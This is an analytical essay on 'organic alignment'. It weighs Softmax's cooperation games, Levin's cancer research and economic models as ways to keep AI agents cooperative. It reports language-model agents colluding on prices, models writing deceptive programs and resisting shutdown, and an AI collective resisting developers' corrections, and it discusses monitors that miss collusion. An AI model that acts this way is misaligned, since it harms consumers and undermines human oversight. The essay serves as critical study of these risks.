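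In the benchmark's first game, Cogs vs Clips, agents called Cogs gather resources, manage their energy and make objects called HEARTs, while defending their colony from a swarm called the Clips. The Cogs can communicate only by moving and displaying symbols, so they have to develop shared conventions. The team receives one score.

This is a sensible way to measure teamwork, but it reveals little about motives. Because the agents share a score, one that cared about its teammates would play just like one that cared only about points. Softmax intends to add human players and games in which agents have to develop shared goals and values, but the description of the benchmark includes no results. The software that ran the game is already obsolete, and its package page, *cogames* (2026), directs users to a replacement called Coworld.

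In August 2026, Softmax's *Lobby* listed 44 shared game worlds, which Softmax calls "coworlds". A few are cooperative, such as Jumper, in which players climb on one another to cross pits and reach a flag. Many are contests. In Zero Sum, eight pairs of agents fight until one pair is left, and then its two members have to fight each other. The most useful for alignment are mixed-motive games, in which the players' interests partly conflict. In Cogherence, players compete for prizes and can talk in public and in private, but their promises aren't binding. Unlike Cogs vs Clips, games like this let an agent gain by betraying a partner.

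Softmax's *Hanabi*, a version of the card game, shows what these leagues can and can't measure. Four players can each see everyone's cards except their own, and they have eight tokens to spend on hints about one another's hands. They try to build five stacks of cards in order, and all receive the same score, from 0 to 25. To do well, a player has to work out what a partner meant by a hint. Every player is the same language model, Claude, with a different prompt. Entrants compete by writing better prompts, and the model's weights don't change. A high score would therefore show that a conventional language model can cooperate when the game gives it a shared goal, but not that agents had acquired a shared goal themselves.

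By November 2026, Softmax's *Train, eval, test, repeat* was inviting people to build players with the help of coding agents and enter them in live leagues. It promises that the cooperation and negotiation agents learn there will "carry into the real world". Softmax could test this claim, but it offers no measurements.

### Red button, blue button

*Red Button, Blue Button* (Agarwal, 2026), the closest Softmax's essays come to an experiment, compares language models using a puzzle that spread on Twitter. Everyone privately presses a red or a blue button. If more than half press blue, everyone survives. Otherwise, only those who pressed red survive.

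Language models often chose blue, which Agarwal regards as the cooperative answer, when they answered quickly. They chose red more often when they reasoned at length, on the grounds that anyone who presses red survives whatever others do. Agarwal does not consider the comparison conclusive, because small changes in wording change the answers.

Neither button is simply the right one. The table shows what happens in a group of 100:

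| People who press blue | Deaths |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 10 |
| 49 | 49 |
| 51 | 0 |
| 100 | 0 |

The worst results come from a nearly even split, so an agent that wants everyone to live should press whatever it expects most others to press. Agarwal argues that formal reasoning about one's own best move does not account for this, and that blue is the safer habit for a mixed population because it can save everyone even if almost half press the other button.

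If the pattern in the models is real, it is some evidence against Softmax's claim that smarter agents align themselves better, since more reasoning led to the less cooperative answer. The evidence isn't strong, because pressing red harms nobody if everyone does it. Agarwal blames the training, which rewards models for solving mathematics and coding problems that involve no one else.

Agarwal's remedy is "reinforcement learning from social evolution". Agents would train among other agents and be rewarded for finding forms of cooperation that survive even when individuals have reasons to cheat. They would learn to bargain, build a reputation and repair broken trust. Agarwal calls the hoped-for ability supercooperation, but does not report training any agent this way. Agarwal also concedes that agents trained this way might get better at defecting and hiding their motives, and that cooperation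 in nature and society has coexisted with cancer, slavery and factory farming.

Softmax's *Writing* lists two essays from October 2026, both by Bloomin and Shear. "Origins of Trust" discusses two theories of where trust in AI systems comes from. "The Field of AI Alignment" surveys the main approaches, including who funds them and where each is weakest. Softmax presents neither as an experiment. A technical talk from July 2025, listed in Softmax's *Media*, explains how the company uses reinforcement learning to evolve cooperation. Softmax has produced games, a way of scoring teammates and a research programme. Getting its agents to share a goal, and to keep it outside the game, is still an aim.

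### When do agents cooperate with strangers?

Researchers outside Softmax have tested some of the conditions under which cooperation emerges. Kleiman-Weiner, Vientós and colleagues (2025), in *Evolving general cooperation with a Bayesian theory of mind*, studied simulated agents that infer what others want and believe. These agents value another agent's payoff only to the extent that they think that agent would value theirs.

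In simplified form, such an agent tries to maximise

$$u = x + b\,y,$$

where $x$ is its own payoff, $y$ is the other's, and $b$ is its estimate of the probability that the other is a cooperator of the same kind. If helping costs the agent 1 and gives the other 3, it helps when $3b > 1$, so when it thinks the chance is better than one in three. A partner who cheats lowers $b$ and soon stops receiving help. In simulated evolution, these agents outcompeted simpler strategies such as tit-for-tat, which copies the other player's last move. They also cooperated in a wider range of conditions, including one-off meetings that others could observe.

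This is some of the best support for Softmax's view that intelligence helps cooperation, since agents that read others well can cooperate without being exploited. But the researchers built the concern for others into the agents. If $b$ were fixed at zero, the agents would use the same skill only to increase their own payoffs.

Agents might also cooperate more readily if they could inspect one another. In Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner's *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, language models played games by submitting programs that could read each other's code. In some games, both players do well by cooperating, but each does better still by cheating. A player could submit a program that cooperates only with an exact copy of itself. If both players submit this program, both cooperate, and neither can gain by switching to one that cheats. The paper found that language models can reason about such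 programs, but that they wrote deceptive programs as well as cooperative ones, so transparency doesn't guarantee trust. Neural networks are also much harder to read than short programs, so this route to cooperation depends on progress in interpretability.

Cooperation may not carry over to new partners. In Hanabi, for example, one group might learn to treat a hint about red cards as an instruction to play the newest card. A newcomer who took the hint literally would ruin the game, even though everyone wanted to cooperate. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (2025) describes a contest designed to expose this problem in language-model agents. The organisers ranked the entries in scenarios that the contestants had not seen, then had the top five play with one another to decide the winner. The agents fell well short of reliable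 cooperation in new situations, especially when they had to persuade others or enforce a norm. Language models have improved greatly since the contest took place in 2024, so the size of the shortfall is out of date. The method is still useful, and Softmax's leagues would be more informative if they also held back some games and partners for a final test.

### Would the cooperation last?

Agents may cooperate only because it pays. Suppose two agents meet repeatedly, and each earns 3 points a round if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. An agent that defects against a cooperator earns 5 that round, but the other never cooperates with it again. If $w$ is the chance of another round, cooperating throughout earns $3/(1-w)$ on average, and defecting from the start earns $5 + w/(1-w)$. Cooperation pays only if

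$$w \ge \frac{5-3}{5-1} = \frac{1}{2}.$$

If the reward for defecting against a cooperator rises from 5 to 9, the agent needs at least a 75% chance of another round for cooperation to remain in its interest. An AI that becomes more powerful may have more to gain from cheating and need its partners less. It could then stop cooperating even though its goals had not changed, and a long record of good behaviour would not have helped anyone predict this.

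Softmax's defenders could reply that useful habits sometimes turn into real values. Human friendship probably evolved because allies helped people survive, yet most people don't abandon a friend who can no longer help them. Training could do the same for AI, but we shouldn't assume it will. Byrnes's argument gives a reason for doubt, because humans may come to care about their friends only through innate drives that an AI would lack. One test would be to give trained agents a chance to profit by cheating a partner, with no risk of discovery and no further rounds. Agents that valued the partner would still cooperate. Agents that suspected a test might cooperate too, so cheating would be stronger evidence than cooperation.

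Agents could also care sincerely about the group but decide that humans don't belong to it. A comment on *Alignment first intelligence later* suggests that organically aligned AIs might come to view humans as parasites. Softmax's definition of organic alignment allows for this because it is based on groups whose members depend on one another, and capable AIs might not depend on people for long.

Another objection is that evolution's record can't tell us whether self-organisation is better than design. Softmax points out that organic alignment is the form that has evolved most often, but evolution could not have produced the alternative, because it has no designer to draw up a plan and impose it on the parts. A fair reply is that people can design from the top down and still often choose decentralised methods, such as markets and the frequency response of generators, which work with far less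 information than a central planner would need. Yet people also regulate markets and run control centres for their grids. Human experience therefore supports combining the two kinds of control, which is less than Softmax claims for the organic kind.

Softmax describes cells as learning to come together, but the cells of an animal normally descend from one fertilised egg. They have nearly identical genes, and most of them can pass those genes on only by helping the body to reproduce. Metta AI, an open-source research project that shares its software with Softmax's games, set out to study how kinship affects cooperation among artificial agents. Developers can copy a model exactly, so AI agents can be more alike than any siblings, but this doesn't give them a common goal. Two copies of the same chess program still try to beat each other, because each one's goal is to win for its own side.

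## What stops a part from turning against the whole?

An AI agent that cheats its partners once cheating benefits it would be doing roughly what a cancer cell does. Cancer is the standard biological example of defection. *Cancer across the tree of life* (Aktipis, Boddy and colleagues, 2015) identifies five kinds of cooperation that keep a body working: cells stop dividing when a tissue has enough of them, die when they should, do specialised jobs, share out resources and keep their surroundings in good condition. Cancer cells cheat on all five, so they keep multiplying, survive when they should die, use up resources and damage the tissue around them.

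### Levin's account of cancer

Levin thinks cancer begins when a cell loses contact with the signals that carry the body's larger goals, an idea set out in *From Cancer to AI Alignment* (Lyons, Pio-Lopez and Levin, 2026). Healthy cells share their voltages through gap junctions, so each one responds to the state of the whole tissue. A cancer-causing gene or long-lasting stress can cut a cell off from this network. The cell then goes back to mostly feeding, moving and dividing, as single cells did before animals existed, and treats the rest of the body as its environment. On this view, a cancer cell is no more selfish than a healthy one, but its "self" now includes only that one cell.

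If that is right, restoring the body's electrical signals should prevent some tumours even when the faulty gene is still active. *Transmembrane voltage potential of somatic cells controls oncogene-mediated tumorigenesis at long-range* (Chernet and Levin, 2014) tested this in frog embryos. The researchers injected one cell of a 16-cell embryo with the instructions for a human cancer-causing protein. This protein produces tumour-like growths in up to half of embryos. They injected a distant cell with the instructions for a potassium channel that makes cells more negative inside. Growths appeared in 29% fewer embryos with one cancer-causing protein and about 35% fewer with another, although the cancer-causing proteins were still present in the tissue.

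Voltage can also reverse growths that already exist. In *Use of genetically encoded, light-gated ion translocators to control tumorigenesis*, Chernet, Adams and colleagues (2016) gave the cancer-prone cells proteins that make the cells more negative under light. Early exposure to light cut the number of embryos with growths by 31 to 32%. When the team waited until the growths had formed, light increased by 31% the number of embryos whose growths turned back into normal tissue.

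*Beyond Neurons* describes the reverse experiment, in which researchers made certain cells in frog embryos less electrically negative, without adding a cancer gene or damaging any DNA. Pigment cells then multiplied and invaded the blood vessels and brain. Changing cells in the head affected pigment cells in the tail.

So signals from elsewhere in the body can promote or suppress cancerous behaviour. But in the suppression experiments, about two thirds of the expected growths still appeared. Chernet and Levin traced the effect to butyrate, a chemical that gut bacteria probably produce and that alters gene activity. Such a chemical could slow cell division without giving the cell any information about the body's shape, so the result is better evidence that voltage can control cancerous behaviour than that cancer cells have a shrunken self.

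Another result from the same laboratory is awkward for the theory, because if isolation causes cancer, closing gap junctions should produce more tumours. *Long-range gap junctional signaling controls oncogene-mediated tumorigenesis in Xenopus laevis embryos* (Chernet, Fields and Levin, 2015) reports that blocking the junctions lowered the incidence of tumours by 5.8 to 15.8%, with the largest drop when the blocked cells were far from the tumour. Adding junctions that stay open, either far from the tumour or throughout the embryo, raised the incidence by 6.4 to 11.4%. In all five embryos that the team checked, the tumour was still connected to its host.

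Mice that lack one of the proteins that form gap junctions, the channels between neighbouring cells, get 25 times as many spontaneous liver tumours as normal mice. Most human tumour cells also have fewer gap junctions than healthy cells. But breast cancers and melanomas can use gap junctions to spread. The channels evidently carry harmful signals as well as helpful ones, so their effect depends on what passes through them.

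It is also unclear how often abnormal voltage is a cause of cancer rather than a result. Desoyer, Šupe and colleagues (2026), in *Cancer*, reviewed 26 studies and found that cancer cells consistently have a less negative voltage than healthy ones. In liver cancer stem cells, for example, the voltage was about −7 millivolts, compared with −23 in healthy cells. They conclude that the change sometimes results from cancer-causing genes and sometimes contributes to cancer.

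### Mutations or disordered tissue?

Most cancer researchers trace cancer to mutations. In the somatic mutation theory, a mutation lets one cell divide when it shouldn't, its descendants pick up further mutations, and the fastest-growing ones take over. The main rival, tissue organisation field theory, traces cancer to the cell's surroundings. According to *Characterizing causality in cancer*, the mutation theory assumes that a cell rests unless something makes it divide, while the tissue theory assumes that a cell divides unless the tissue restrains it, so cancer appears when that restraint fails.

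*The end of the genetic paradigm of cancer* (Huang, Soto and Sonnenschein, 2025) collects findings that are hard to explain by mutations alone. Healthy tissue often contains mutations that supposedly drive cancer. So does Barrett's oesophagus, a change in the lining of the gullet, but only about 1% of cases become cancerous. Some tumours have few or no consistent driver mutations. Soto and Sonnenschein founded the tissue theory, so they are not neutral. The first two findings are also weaker than they look, because a mutation can contribute to cancer without being enough to cause it, just as smoking contributes to lung cancer even though most smokers never get it.

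In *Critically assessing atavism, an evolution-centered and deterministic hypothesis on cancer*, Daignan-Fornier and Pradeu (2024) say a major strength of the mutation theory is that researchers have identified several mutations that contribute to cancer. But they note that many carcinogens cause no mutations, and that asbestos fibres, for example, may act by altering tissue.

They mainly criticise a third theory, atavism, which holds that cancer cells switch on a survival programme left over from single-celled ancestors. They object that unused genes decay, and that nothing would have preserved this programme for a billion years, since cancer cells normally die with their host. Levin's talk of "ancient" goals sounds similar, but his account can avoid the objection. Healthy cells still divide and migrate in embryos and wounds, so a cancer cell needs no dormant programme to do the same. In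 that case, however, calling the goals "ancient" explains very little about why cancer cells behave as they do.

Levin's own experiments fit the view that cancer depends on both changes inside cells and the signals cells receive. In most of them, a cancer-causing gene started the growth, and the body's electrical state affected how likely a tumor was. An engineer who builds machines from competent parts would therefore need to guard against parts that change internally and also against healthy parts that receive the wrong signals.

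### Why cells mostly cooperate

An animal's cells cooperate partly because their descent from one egg makes them such close relatives. *Multicellularity in animals* explains why this matters. A gene that makes a cell sacrifice its own reproduction can spread only if

$$r\,b > c,$$

where $c$ is the cost to the cell, $b$ is the benefit to the others, and $r$ is their relatedness, the probability that they carry the same gene through common descent. Suppose the cost is 2 and the benefit is 3. Among clones $r$ is 1, and since 3 is more than 2, the gene spreads. Among full siblings $r$ is one half, the weighted benefit is only 1.5, and the gene dies out.

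In *Experimental evolution reveals that high relatedness protects multicellular cooperation from cheaters*, Bastiaans, Debets and Aanen (2016) let two variants of a fungus evolve, one able to fuse with other individuals and one unable to. Cooperation stayed high in the variant that could not fuse. In the variant that could, cheats evolved in every line and spore yield fell threefold on average. The cheats contributed less to the shared body and did well only by fusing with fungi that contributed more.

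Some organisms form from separate individuals. Social amoebae live alone in the soil and gather into one body when food runs out. *Parallel evolution of the G protein-coupled receptor GrlG* notes that such organisms need additional mechanisms to limit conflict, because they do not grow from a single cell, which would make their cells related.

Starting from one cell isn't enough for a complex body either. *Conflict-reducing innovations in development enable increased multicellular complexity* compared many species and found no significant link between a strict single-cell start and the number of cells or cell types. It did find a link with setting aside, early in development, the cells that become eggs and sperm. This probably matters because a skin or liver cell then has almost no way to pass descendants to the next generation, however much it multiplies.

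Cells also become less related during life because they copy their DNA imperfectly, so the body has to police them. A cell with badly damaged DNA usually kills itself, and immune cells kill many of those that don't. Chernet and Levin saw white blood cells gather around the growths in their tadpoles. But tumours can evolve ways to evade these defences, and cancer remains one of the most common causes of death.

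### Which of these conditions do AI agents meet?

Copies of one model resemble clones, while agents from different makers are more like amoebae that have just come together. The table compares both with animal cells.

| What keeps cells cooperating | Copies of one model | Agents from different makers |
|---|---|---|
| They start with the same genes | Same weights, but prompts can give them different goals | Different weights and goals |
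| They leave descendants only through the body | Similar, if training rewards the whole group | Each maker usually rewards its own agent |
| They change little during life | No change while the weights stay fixed | The same, but each maker updates separately |
| The body can destroy a bad cell | One developer can stop every copy it hosts | Nobody can stop them all |

The second row matters most. Evolution makes clones cooperate because it favours genes that leave more copies in total. Training has the same effect only if the developer adds up the rewards of all the copies. One copy that takes five points from another then adds nothing to the total, so training doesn't encourage the theft. If each copy's reward counts separately and only the winners shape the next version, training can encourage theft even between copies with identical weights.

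Copies with fixed weights have an advantage over cells in that they don't mutate as they work, but they tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose three agents check a report and each misses one error in ten. If their mistakes are independent, all three will miss only one error in a thousand, but if they are copies with the same blind spots, they may all miss the same one in ten. A malicious message that takes over one copy will probably work on the others too.

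The parts of today's machines are even less likely to turn against the whole, because they have no goals of their own to revert to. Engineers also separate the layers of a machine and correct errors in the lower ones, which is why Pezzulo and Levin don't yet worry about "robot cancer".

Their own design would remove this protection, because its parts would have separate goals and would change during use. Pezzulo and Levin accept that defection is a risk of any multiscale competency architecture, and say that the whole must constantly work to keep its parts' incentives in line with its goals. They don't explain how an engineer would do this in a machine.

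### Misalignment as an unwanted side effect

Lyons and colleagues offer a way to do this, starting from the economic idea of an externality, a cost that falls on someone who never agreed to it. For example, Alice throws loud parties that keep her neighbour Bob awake. If the parties are worth $10 to Alice and the lost sleep costs Bob $20, he can pay her $15 to stop, which leaves each of them $5 better off. If the figures are reversed, Bob can't offer enough, so he puts up with the noise.

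Lyons and colleagues argue that a perfectly rational Bob has chosen the outcome in both cases, so externalities cannot exist within economics. Many economists would answer that bargaining is often too costly, as when a factory's smoke reaches a million people. Lyons and colleagues reject this because a rational person weighs the cost of bargaining like any other cost.

Lyons and colleagues' solution is to limit what an agent can choose. They define an externality as an event that matters to an agent's goals but lies outside its cognitive light cone. Carbon monoxide is an example, because it can kill people who have no means of noticing it. A detector brings the gas within the range of things they can deal with. Cancer is an externality in the same sense, because the body can't regulate what the tumour does. An AI would be misaligned with people when its effects on them escape their control.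 Lyons and colleagues therefore treat alignment as an engineering problem of connecting agents through shared signals, and say it does not depend on whether the agents' values match.

This captures one real danger, that an AI might affect people in ways they can't detect or influence. But it counts too many things as misalignment and misses others. The paper says a storm is not an externality for someone who can insure against it. An uninsurable storm would then seem to be an externality, even though no agent has the wrong goals.

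Extortion is the more serious problem. Suppose Alice doesn't enjoy parties but knows that Bob will pay up to $20 for quiet. She can threaten to throw one every night and collect the money. The externality is gone because Bob has chosen to pay, but he is worse off than if Alice had never threatened him. By the same reasoning, an AI that threatened people and always kept its bargains would count as aligned. To rule this out, someone has to make a value judgement that Bob has a right to quiet.

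### Could a market keep AI agents in line?

Lyons and colleagues propose a remedy called an "alignment compiler", a market that would steer AI agents towards outcomes people want. They model it on a proposal for central banks. Suppose a bank wants the total money value of what a country produces to grow by 5% a year, and traders can buy a contract that pays $1 for each percentage point of growth. If the contract trades at $6, traders expect 6% growth, so the bank tightens policy until the price falls to $5. The bank doesn't need a detailed model of the economy, because traders who know something useful can profit by acting on it.

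In the same way, people and AI agents would trade contracts on the outcomes people want. The prices would show what each side had to change. Lyons and colleagues expect the chance of profit to make the AI agents answer honestly. They report no test of the idea.

The plan works best for harms that are easy to measure, such as agents overloading a shared computer network. Statistics offices publish growth figures, but not figures for how well AI agents serve people. If the contract paid out on a substitute measure, such as how satisfied people said they were, agents would gain by raising that measure, even if they served people no better.

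Traders who can affect the outcome can profit by causing harm. Suppose a contract pays $100 if the year passes without a serious AI accident, and it trades at $95. An AI that sells 1,000 contracts receives $95,000. If no accident happens, it pays out $100,000 and loses $5,000. If it causes an accident, it pays nothing and keeps the $95,000. Courts and prisons limit this kind of fraud in ordinary markets. A market with AI traders would need similar control over them, but that control is what the market is supposed to provide.

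Accurate prices also require traders to compete, and language-model agents often collude instead. *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes simulations in which agents set prices for identical goods and could message one another. Nobody told them to cooperate. In one run, an agent would raise its price and the other two would follow, so the price climbed step by step. In another, the agents agreed to fix prices at the start.

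Agents don't always need to communicate to collude. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) describes an experiment in which two language models each ran a firm that could sell the same two products. Without any communication, each firm withdrew from the product that the other could make more cheaply, which left both with less competition. Collusion has also appeared in Vending-Bench, a broader business simulation run by the testing company Andon Labs. According to *Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance* (2026), the company reported in February 2026 that Claude Opus 4.6 had proposed common prices to rival agents in the simulation and later noted that "my pricing coordination worked".

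Larger groups find it harder. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) ran ten simulations of up to 1,000 rounds for each number of sellers:

| Sellers | Average rounds before lasting collusion |
|---|---|
| 2 | 195 |
| 3 | 208 |
| 4 | 542 |
| 5 | Never within 1,000 rounds |

This suggests that a market with many independent agents would be safer. But the sellers all used the same fairly small model, a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, and more capable agents might be able to collude in larger groups.

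*AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026), a survey of trading agents, adds that sellers in one simulated auction colluded much more when they could message each other. As with gap junctions and tumours, more communication made the problem worse. Regulatory oversight reduced the collusion, while pressure from an authority figure increased it. Most of this evidence comes from simulated markets, and few studies have observed agents trading together in a live one. The survey also points out that no one can tell from a single firm's records whether agents are copying one another or about to fail together, so a regulator would need data from many firms at once.

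Like price-fixing agents, the cells of an advanced cancer may cooperate in ways that harm others. *Principles of cooperation across systems* suggests that these cells may start to divide up work and share useful chemicals again, but to benefit the tumour instead of the body.

### Would an immune system be enough?

Emmett Shear of Softmax accepts that organic alignment can fail through defection. In an exchange with a critic on Twitter, Shear compared its typical failures to cancer and those of hierarchical alignment to coups. Shear argues that a collective needs members that try to stay aligned and are good at it, plus an immune system that steps in when they fail. In Shear's view, an AI that tried to grow until it controlled everything would already be cancerous. The critic replied that an immune system gives false security if attacking is much easier than defending.

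A simple model shows how demanding the defence could be. Suppose each defecting agent becomes $R$ agents in a day, and the immune system then removes a share $d$ of them. The number of defectors is multiplied each day by $R(1-d)$, so it shrinks only if

$$d > 1 - \frac{1}{R}.$$

If defectors double every day, the defence has to remove more than half of them daily to reduce their number. If they multiply tenfold, it has to remove more than 90%, and if they multiply a hundredfold, more than 99%. Human cells usually take most of a day or longer to divide, while a program can copy itself in minutes if it has computers to run on. Limiting access to computers would therefore be one of the best defences, much as the lack of a blood supply keeps a tumour from growing large.

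Unlike bodies, defenders of AI systems could pause every agent at once, restore an earlier version from a backup, and rehearse against thousands of simulated attacks. But a body can lose many cells to a tumour before it suffers serious harm, whereas a single AI agent with access to a power grid might cause serious harm with one successful attack. The model also assumes that the immune system recognises defectors. The finance survey describes a study in which the language model whose stated reasoning was most faithful to its actual reasoning still kept prices above the competitive level. Reading only what agents write would miss some collusion, so monitors would also have to watch prices and other results.

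An immune system can also resist changes that people want. Pezzulo and Levin note that when researchers prompt a few cells in a frog embryo to build an extra eye, those cells first have to overcome their neighbours' defences against cancer, which oppose unexpected goals. A collective of AI agents with a strong immune system might resist a correction from its developers in the same way. Its designers would have to give people a way to change its goals that the immune system wouldn't block, and stop defecting agents from using it.

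## Would a well-coordinated system serve human goals?

A collective of AI agents with a perfect immune system would have no defectors, but it could still pursue something that no person wants. Aligning a system's parts with the whole makes the system better at reaching its goals, whatever they are. A healthy tiger, for example, kills more prey than a tiger with cancer. Similarly, the kind of signal that holds an electrical grid at 50 Hz would hold it just as steadily at 60 Hz.

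Coordination is still worth having. A system whose parts do not cooperate will fail to reach even a good goal, and a developer can check one shared goal more easily than thousands of separate ones. But someone has to give the system the right goal and keep the power to change it, because cooperation among the parts does not ensure either.

### Autonomy and the off switch

Pezzulo and Levin want machines that generate and sustain their own goals, as organisms do. Ali Hossaini of King's College London sees that kind of autonomy as the main danger. In *Modelling the Threat from AI*, Hossaini (2025) argues that intelligence alone does not motivate anything. Living things act on their own behalf because they have to find energy to maintain themselves, and bacteria did this long before brains existed. Machines that could fuel and reproduce themselves might spread like an invasive species without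 being intelligent.

Hossaini therefore proposes engineering standards that would stop machines from drawing energy directly from their surroundings, and energy audits of digital networks to look for anything that has begun to maintain itself. Inspectors could measure compliance with the ban on drawing energy, but the ban would apply to solar-powered lawnmowers and not to a program that earned money and rented computers.

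A machine can also have a reason to stay switched on without any drive to survive. Suppose a robot scores one point for each day that it keeps a greenhouse at the right temperature, and it plans 100 days ahead. Its owner wants to switch it off tonight. The robot scores 1 if it allows this and 100 if it blocks the switch. A penalty for blocking the switch works only if it exceeds 99 points, or 999 if the robot plans 1,000 days ahead. A robot that maximizes only today's score gains nothing by resisting.

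An ordinary thermostat never resists being unplugged, because it cannot represent that possibility. Resistance becomes a problem when a system can predict what the off switch does and has goals that extend past the shutdown. Levin calls the scale of the goals a system can pursue its "cognitive light cone", and a larger one gives the system more reasons to resist.

Language models have sometimes resisted shutdown even though nobody designed them to preserve themselves. In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith interprets most of these cases as attempts to finish a task or to protect goals such as being helpful, but allows that some models may have acquired a drive for survival or power in training.

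Some developers reject autonomy as a design goal. Microsoft AI's *Towards Humanist Superintelligence* says the company does not want "an unbounded and unlimited entity with high degrees of autonomy". In September 2026 the company published a draft *Humanist AI Code of Conduct*, meant to guide its models from 2027, as Revell (2026) reports in *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*. According to THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026), the draft requires models to accept shutdown and to fail at a task rather than work around the rules.

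That last requirement conflicts with competency, because competent parts work around whatever blocks them. A machine under Microsoft's rules would have to treat a broken pump as an obstacle to get around and its owner's refusal as a reason to stop. A system that measures only the distance to its setpoint cannot distinguish between the two, so its designers would have to add the distinction. Microsoft's draft describes the behaviour the company wants, but it is not evidence that training can produce it.

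Designers could also leave out the drive for survival. Eric Drexler, an engineer who writes about AI safety, points out that animals' ancestors had to struggle to survive and reproduce, while AI systems have no such history. AI systems could have a survival drive, but they don't have to. Leaving it out would remove one source of trouble, but the greenhouse robot shows that this would not be enough to make a system serve human goals.

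Some parts of a living thing die when signalled to. In a human embryo, the cells between the future fingers die, which separates the fingers. But the body as a whole flees or fights when something threatens to kill it. A machine that copied this arrangement too closely would be able to shut down its own parts but would resist its owners' attempts to shut down the whole. To avoid that, the machine would have to serve people as cells serve the body. But shared genes tie cells to the body, and nothing like that ties a machine to people.

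### Levin's view of alignment

In *Short thoughts on AI alignment*, Levin doubts that anyone can align AI with "human values", because people disagree too much about what those are. Some cultures reject even free thinking and individual agency. He says people will have to choose which values to aim for, state them openly, and admit that many others will find the result less than ideal or even harmful. He does not conclude that all values are equally good.

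This is a good objection to any plan that needs a single list of values for everyone, but it is weaker against narrower aims. An accountant can serve clients of different religions, and people with very different values would agree that an AI should not kill them. Disagreement still matters when people's instructions conflict. If a landlord and a tenant both ask an AI for help with the same dispute, its developers need a rule about what it owes each of them, and any rule favours some values over others.

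Levin also argues that even simple systems have goals and abilities that their makers did not give them. His evidence comes from the self-sorting lists, in which numbers with the same rule clustered together, and from small moving robots made of living cells. One kind, called Anthrobots, assemble themselves from human airway cells and turned out to help damaged nerve tissue heal. Levin finds it encouraging that their first major new ability was helpful, but he does not expect every new ability to be.

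These results support the modest claim that a system can do things its makers neither planned nor predicted. AI developers have seen this many times, as when the automaton grew a third eye on its lizard. It is much less clear whether such surprises amount to *motivations*. The clustering in the lists was modest and may be explainable without a motive. Anthrobots are new, but they are made of human cells, which have a long evolutionary history of repairing wounds.

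Levin's explanation for the surprises goes far beyond this evidence. He proposes that minds already exist in a "latent space" of possibilities, and that people who build a body or a machine give one of these minds a way into the physical world rather than creating it. He calls this ingression, and acknowledges that the existence of the space is highly controversial. The more ordinary explanation is that unplanned behaviour results from a system's parts, its training and its surroundings, and none of the experiments he cites supports ingression over that explanation.

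The disagreement makes little difference to most safety work, since developers should look for unintended goals on either view. It does matter for predicting a system's goals, because if Levin is right, even complete knowledge of the system's design and training could never be enough. His laboratory is studying how closely a system's own motivations match the goals its designers tried to build in, and those measurements could be useful whatever explains them.

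Levin compares alignment to raising children, because parents have to balance their influence against a child's own tendencies. He thinks most questions about AI are old ones, such as how much to control others and how to feel about being replaced by the next generation. The comparison is a useful warning against expecting total control. But children inherit human social instincts, grow up slowly, and cannot copy themselves. Developers can also do things that parents cannot, such as test thousands of copies and restore an earlier version. And while most parents hope their children will one day take over from them, many people don't want AI to do so.

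### Widening the radius of care

*Biology, Buddhism, and AI* (Doctor, Witkowski and colleagues, including Levin, 2022) defines stress as the gap between a system's current state and its best state, care as concern to relieve stress, and intelligence as the ability to find and bring about that relief. A simple organism tries to relieve only its own stress. If the sensors that normally monitor its own state also picked up the state of others, it could use the same machinery to relieve their stress. The paper recommends that designers build only beings with a large capacity for this kind of compassion.

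The biological model is again the gap junction, a channel between cells. When an injury sends a pulse of calcium through these channels, the pulse doesn't identify the injured cell, so the cells that receive it respond as if the injury were their own. Doctor and colleagues say that such cells cooperate because their "self" has grown, not because they have become less selfish. An AI has no such connection to a person. It would have to estimate the person's state from words, cameras or other measurements, and it could always distinguish the person's stress from its own.

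The larger problem is that there are two ways to close a gap. If a person wants a room at 20°C and it is at 15°C, then with $x$ for the actual temperature and $x^*$ for the desired one, the person's stress is

$$|x^* - x| = |20 - 15| = 5.$$

A machine can reduce this stress to zero by heating the room to 20°C or by changing the person so that 15°C feels right. A drug that does the second might be cheaper than heating. The rule "reduce people's stress" therefore needs a further rule about which changes to a person are acceptable. Writing that further rule takes the kind of value judgement that care was supposed to supply.

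Designers would also have to decide whose stress counts. Doctor and colleagues take their ideal from the Bodhisattva, a figure in Buddhism who vows to help all sentient beings to awakening. The world has roughly three chickens for every person, so a machine that gave equal weight to every animal might close poultry farms. Some people would approve, but most of those affected would not have intended this, so even a compassionate system can be misaligned with them.

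Doctor and colleagues consider whether a system could direct the same attention to others to harm them. Their example is Māra, a demon in Buddhist scripture who wants nothing for himself and tries to stop all beings from awakening. They suggest that Māra would be less intelligent than a Bodhisattva, because keeping things as they are takes less measuring and changing than helping everyone flourish. This isn't convincing, since a prison guard who wants nothing to change still has to anticipate every escape plan. Even if it were true, a malicious system could be less intelligent than a perfectly kind one and still far more intelligent than people.

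Care remains a better goal than self-maintenance alone, and engineers can build simple versions of it. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues built simulated agents that valued the payoffs of other agents they took to be cooperators. But Doctor and colleagues built no system, and their claim that greater care brings greater intelligence follows largely from how they define the two. In their framework, a person who takes the Bodhisattva vow acquires an infinite range of care at once. Doctor and colleagues draw a separate light cone for what an agent can physically reach, to avoid implying that this person can suddenly do more.

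An AI that depends on people has a reason to keep them available and useful, even if it does not care about them, but this is much less than serving their goals. Doctor and colleagues note that artificial systems often rely on humans to maintain them, and suggest treating the machine and its maintainers as a single system. As long as an AI relies on its maintainers, harming them would also harm the AI. It could still control them, as dairy farmers depend on cows but control where they live and when they breed.

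### Settling for bounded alignment

Ali Minai, an engineer at the University of Cincinnati, argues in *Bounded Alignment* (2025) that a machine with general intelligence can never be perfectly aligned, just as no person or dog is perfectly behaved. He proposes a weaker standard, modelled on the idea of bounded rationality in economics. An agent meets it if its behaviour is "almost always acceptable – though not necessarily optimal" to almost everyone it affects.

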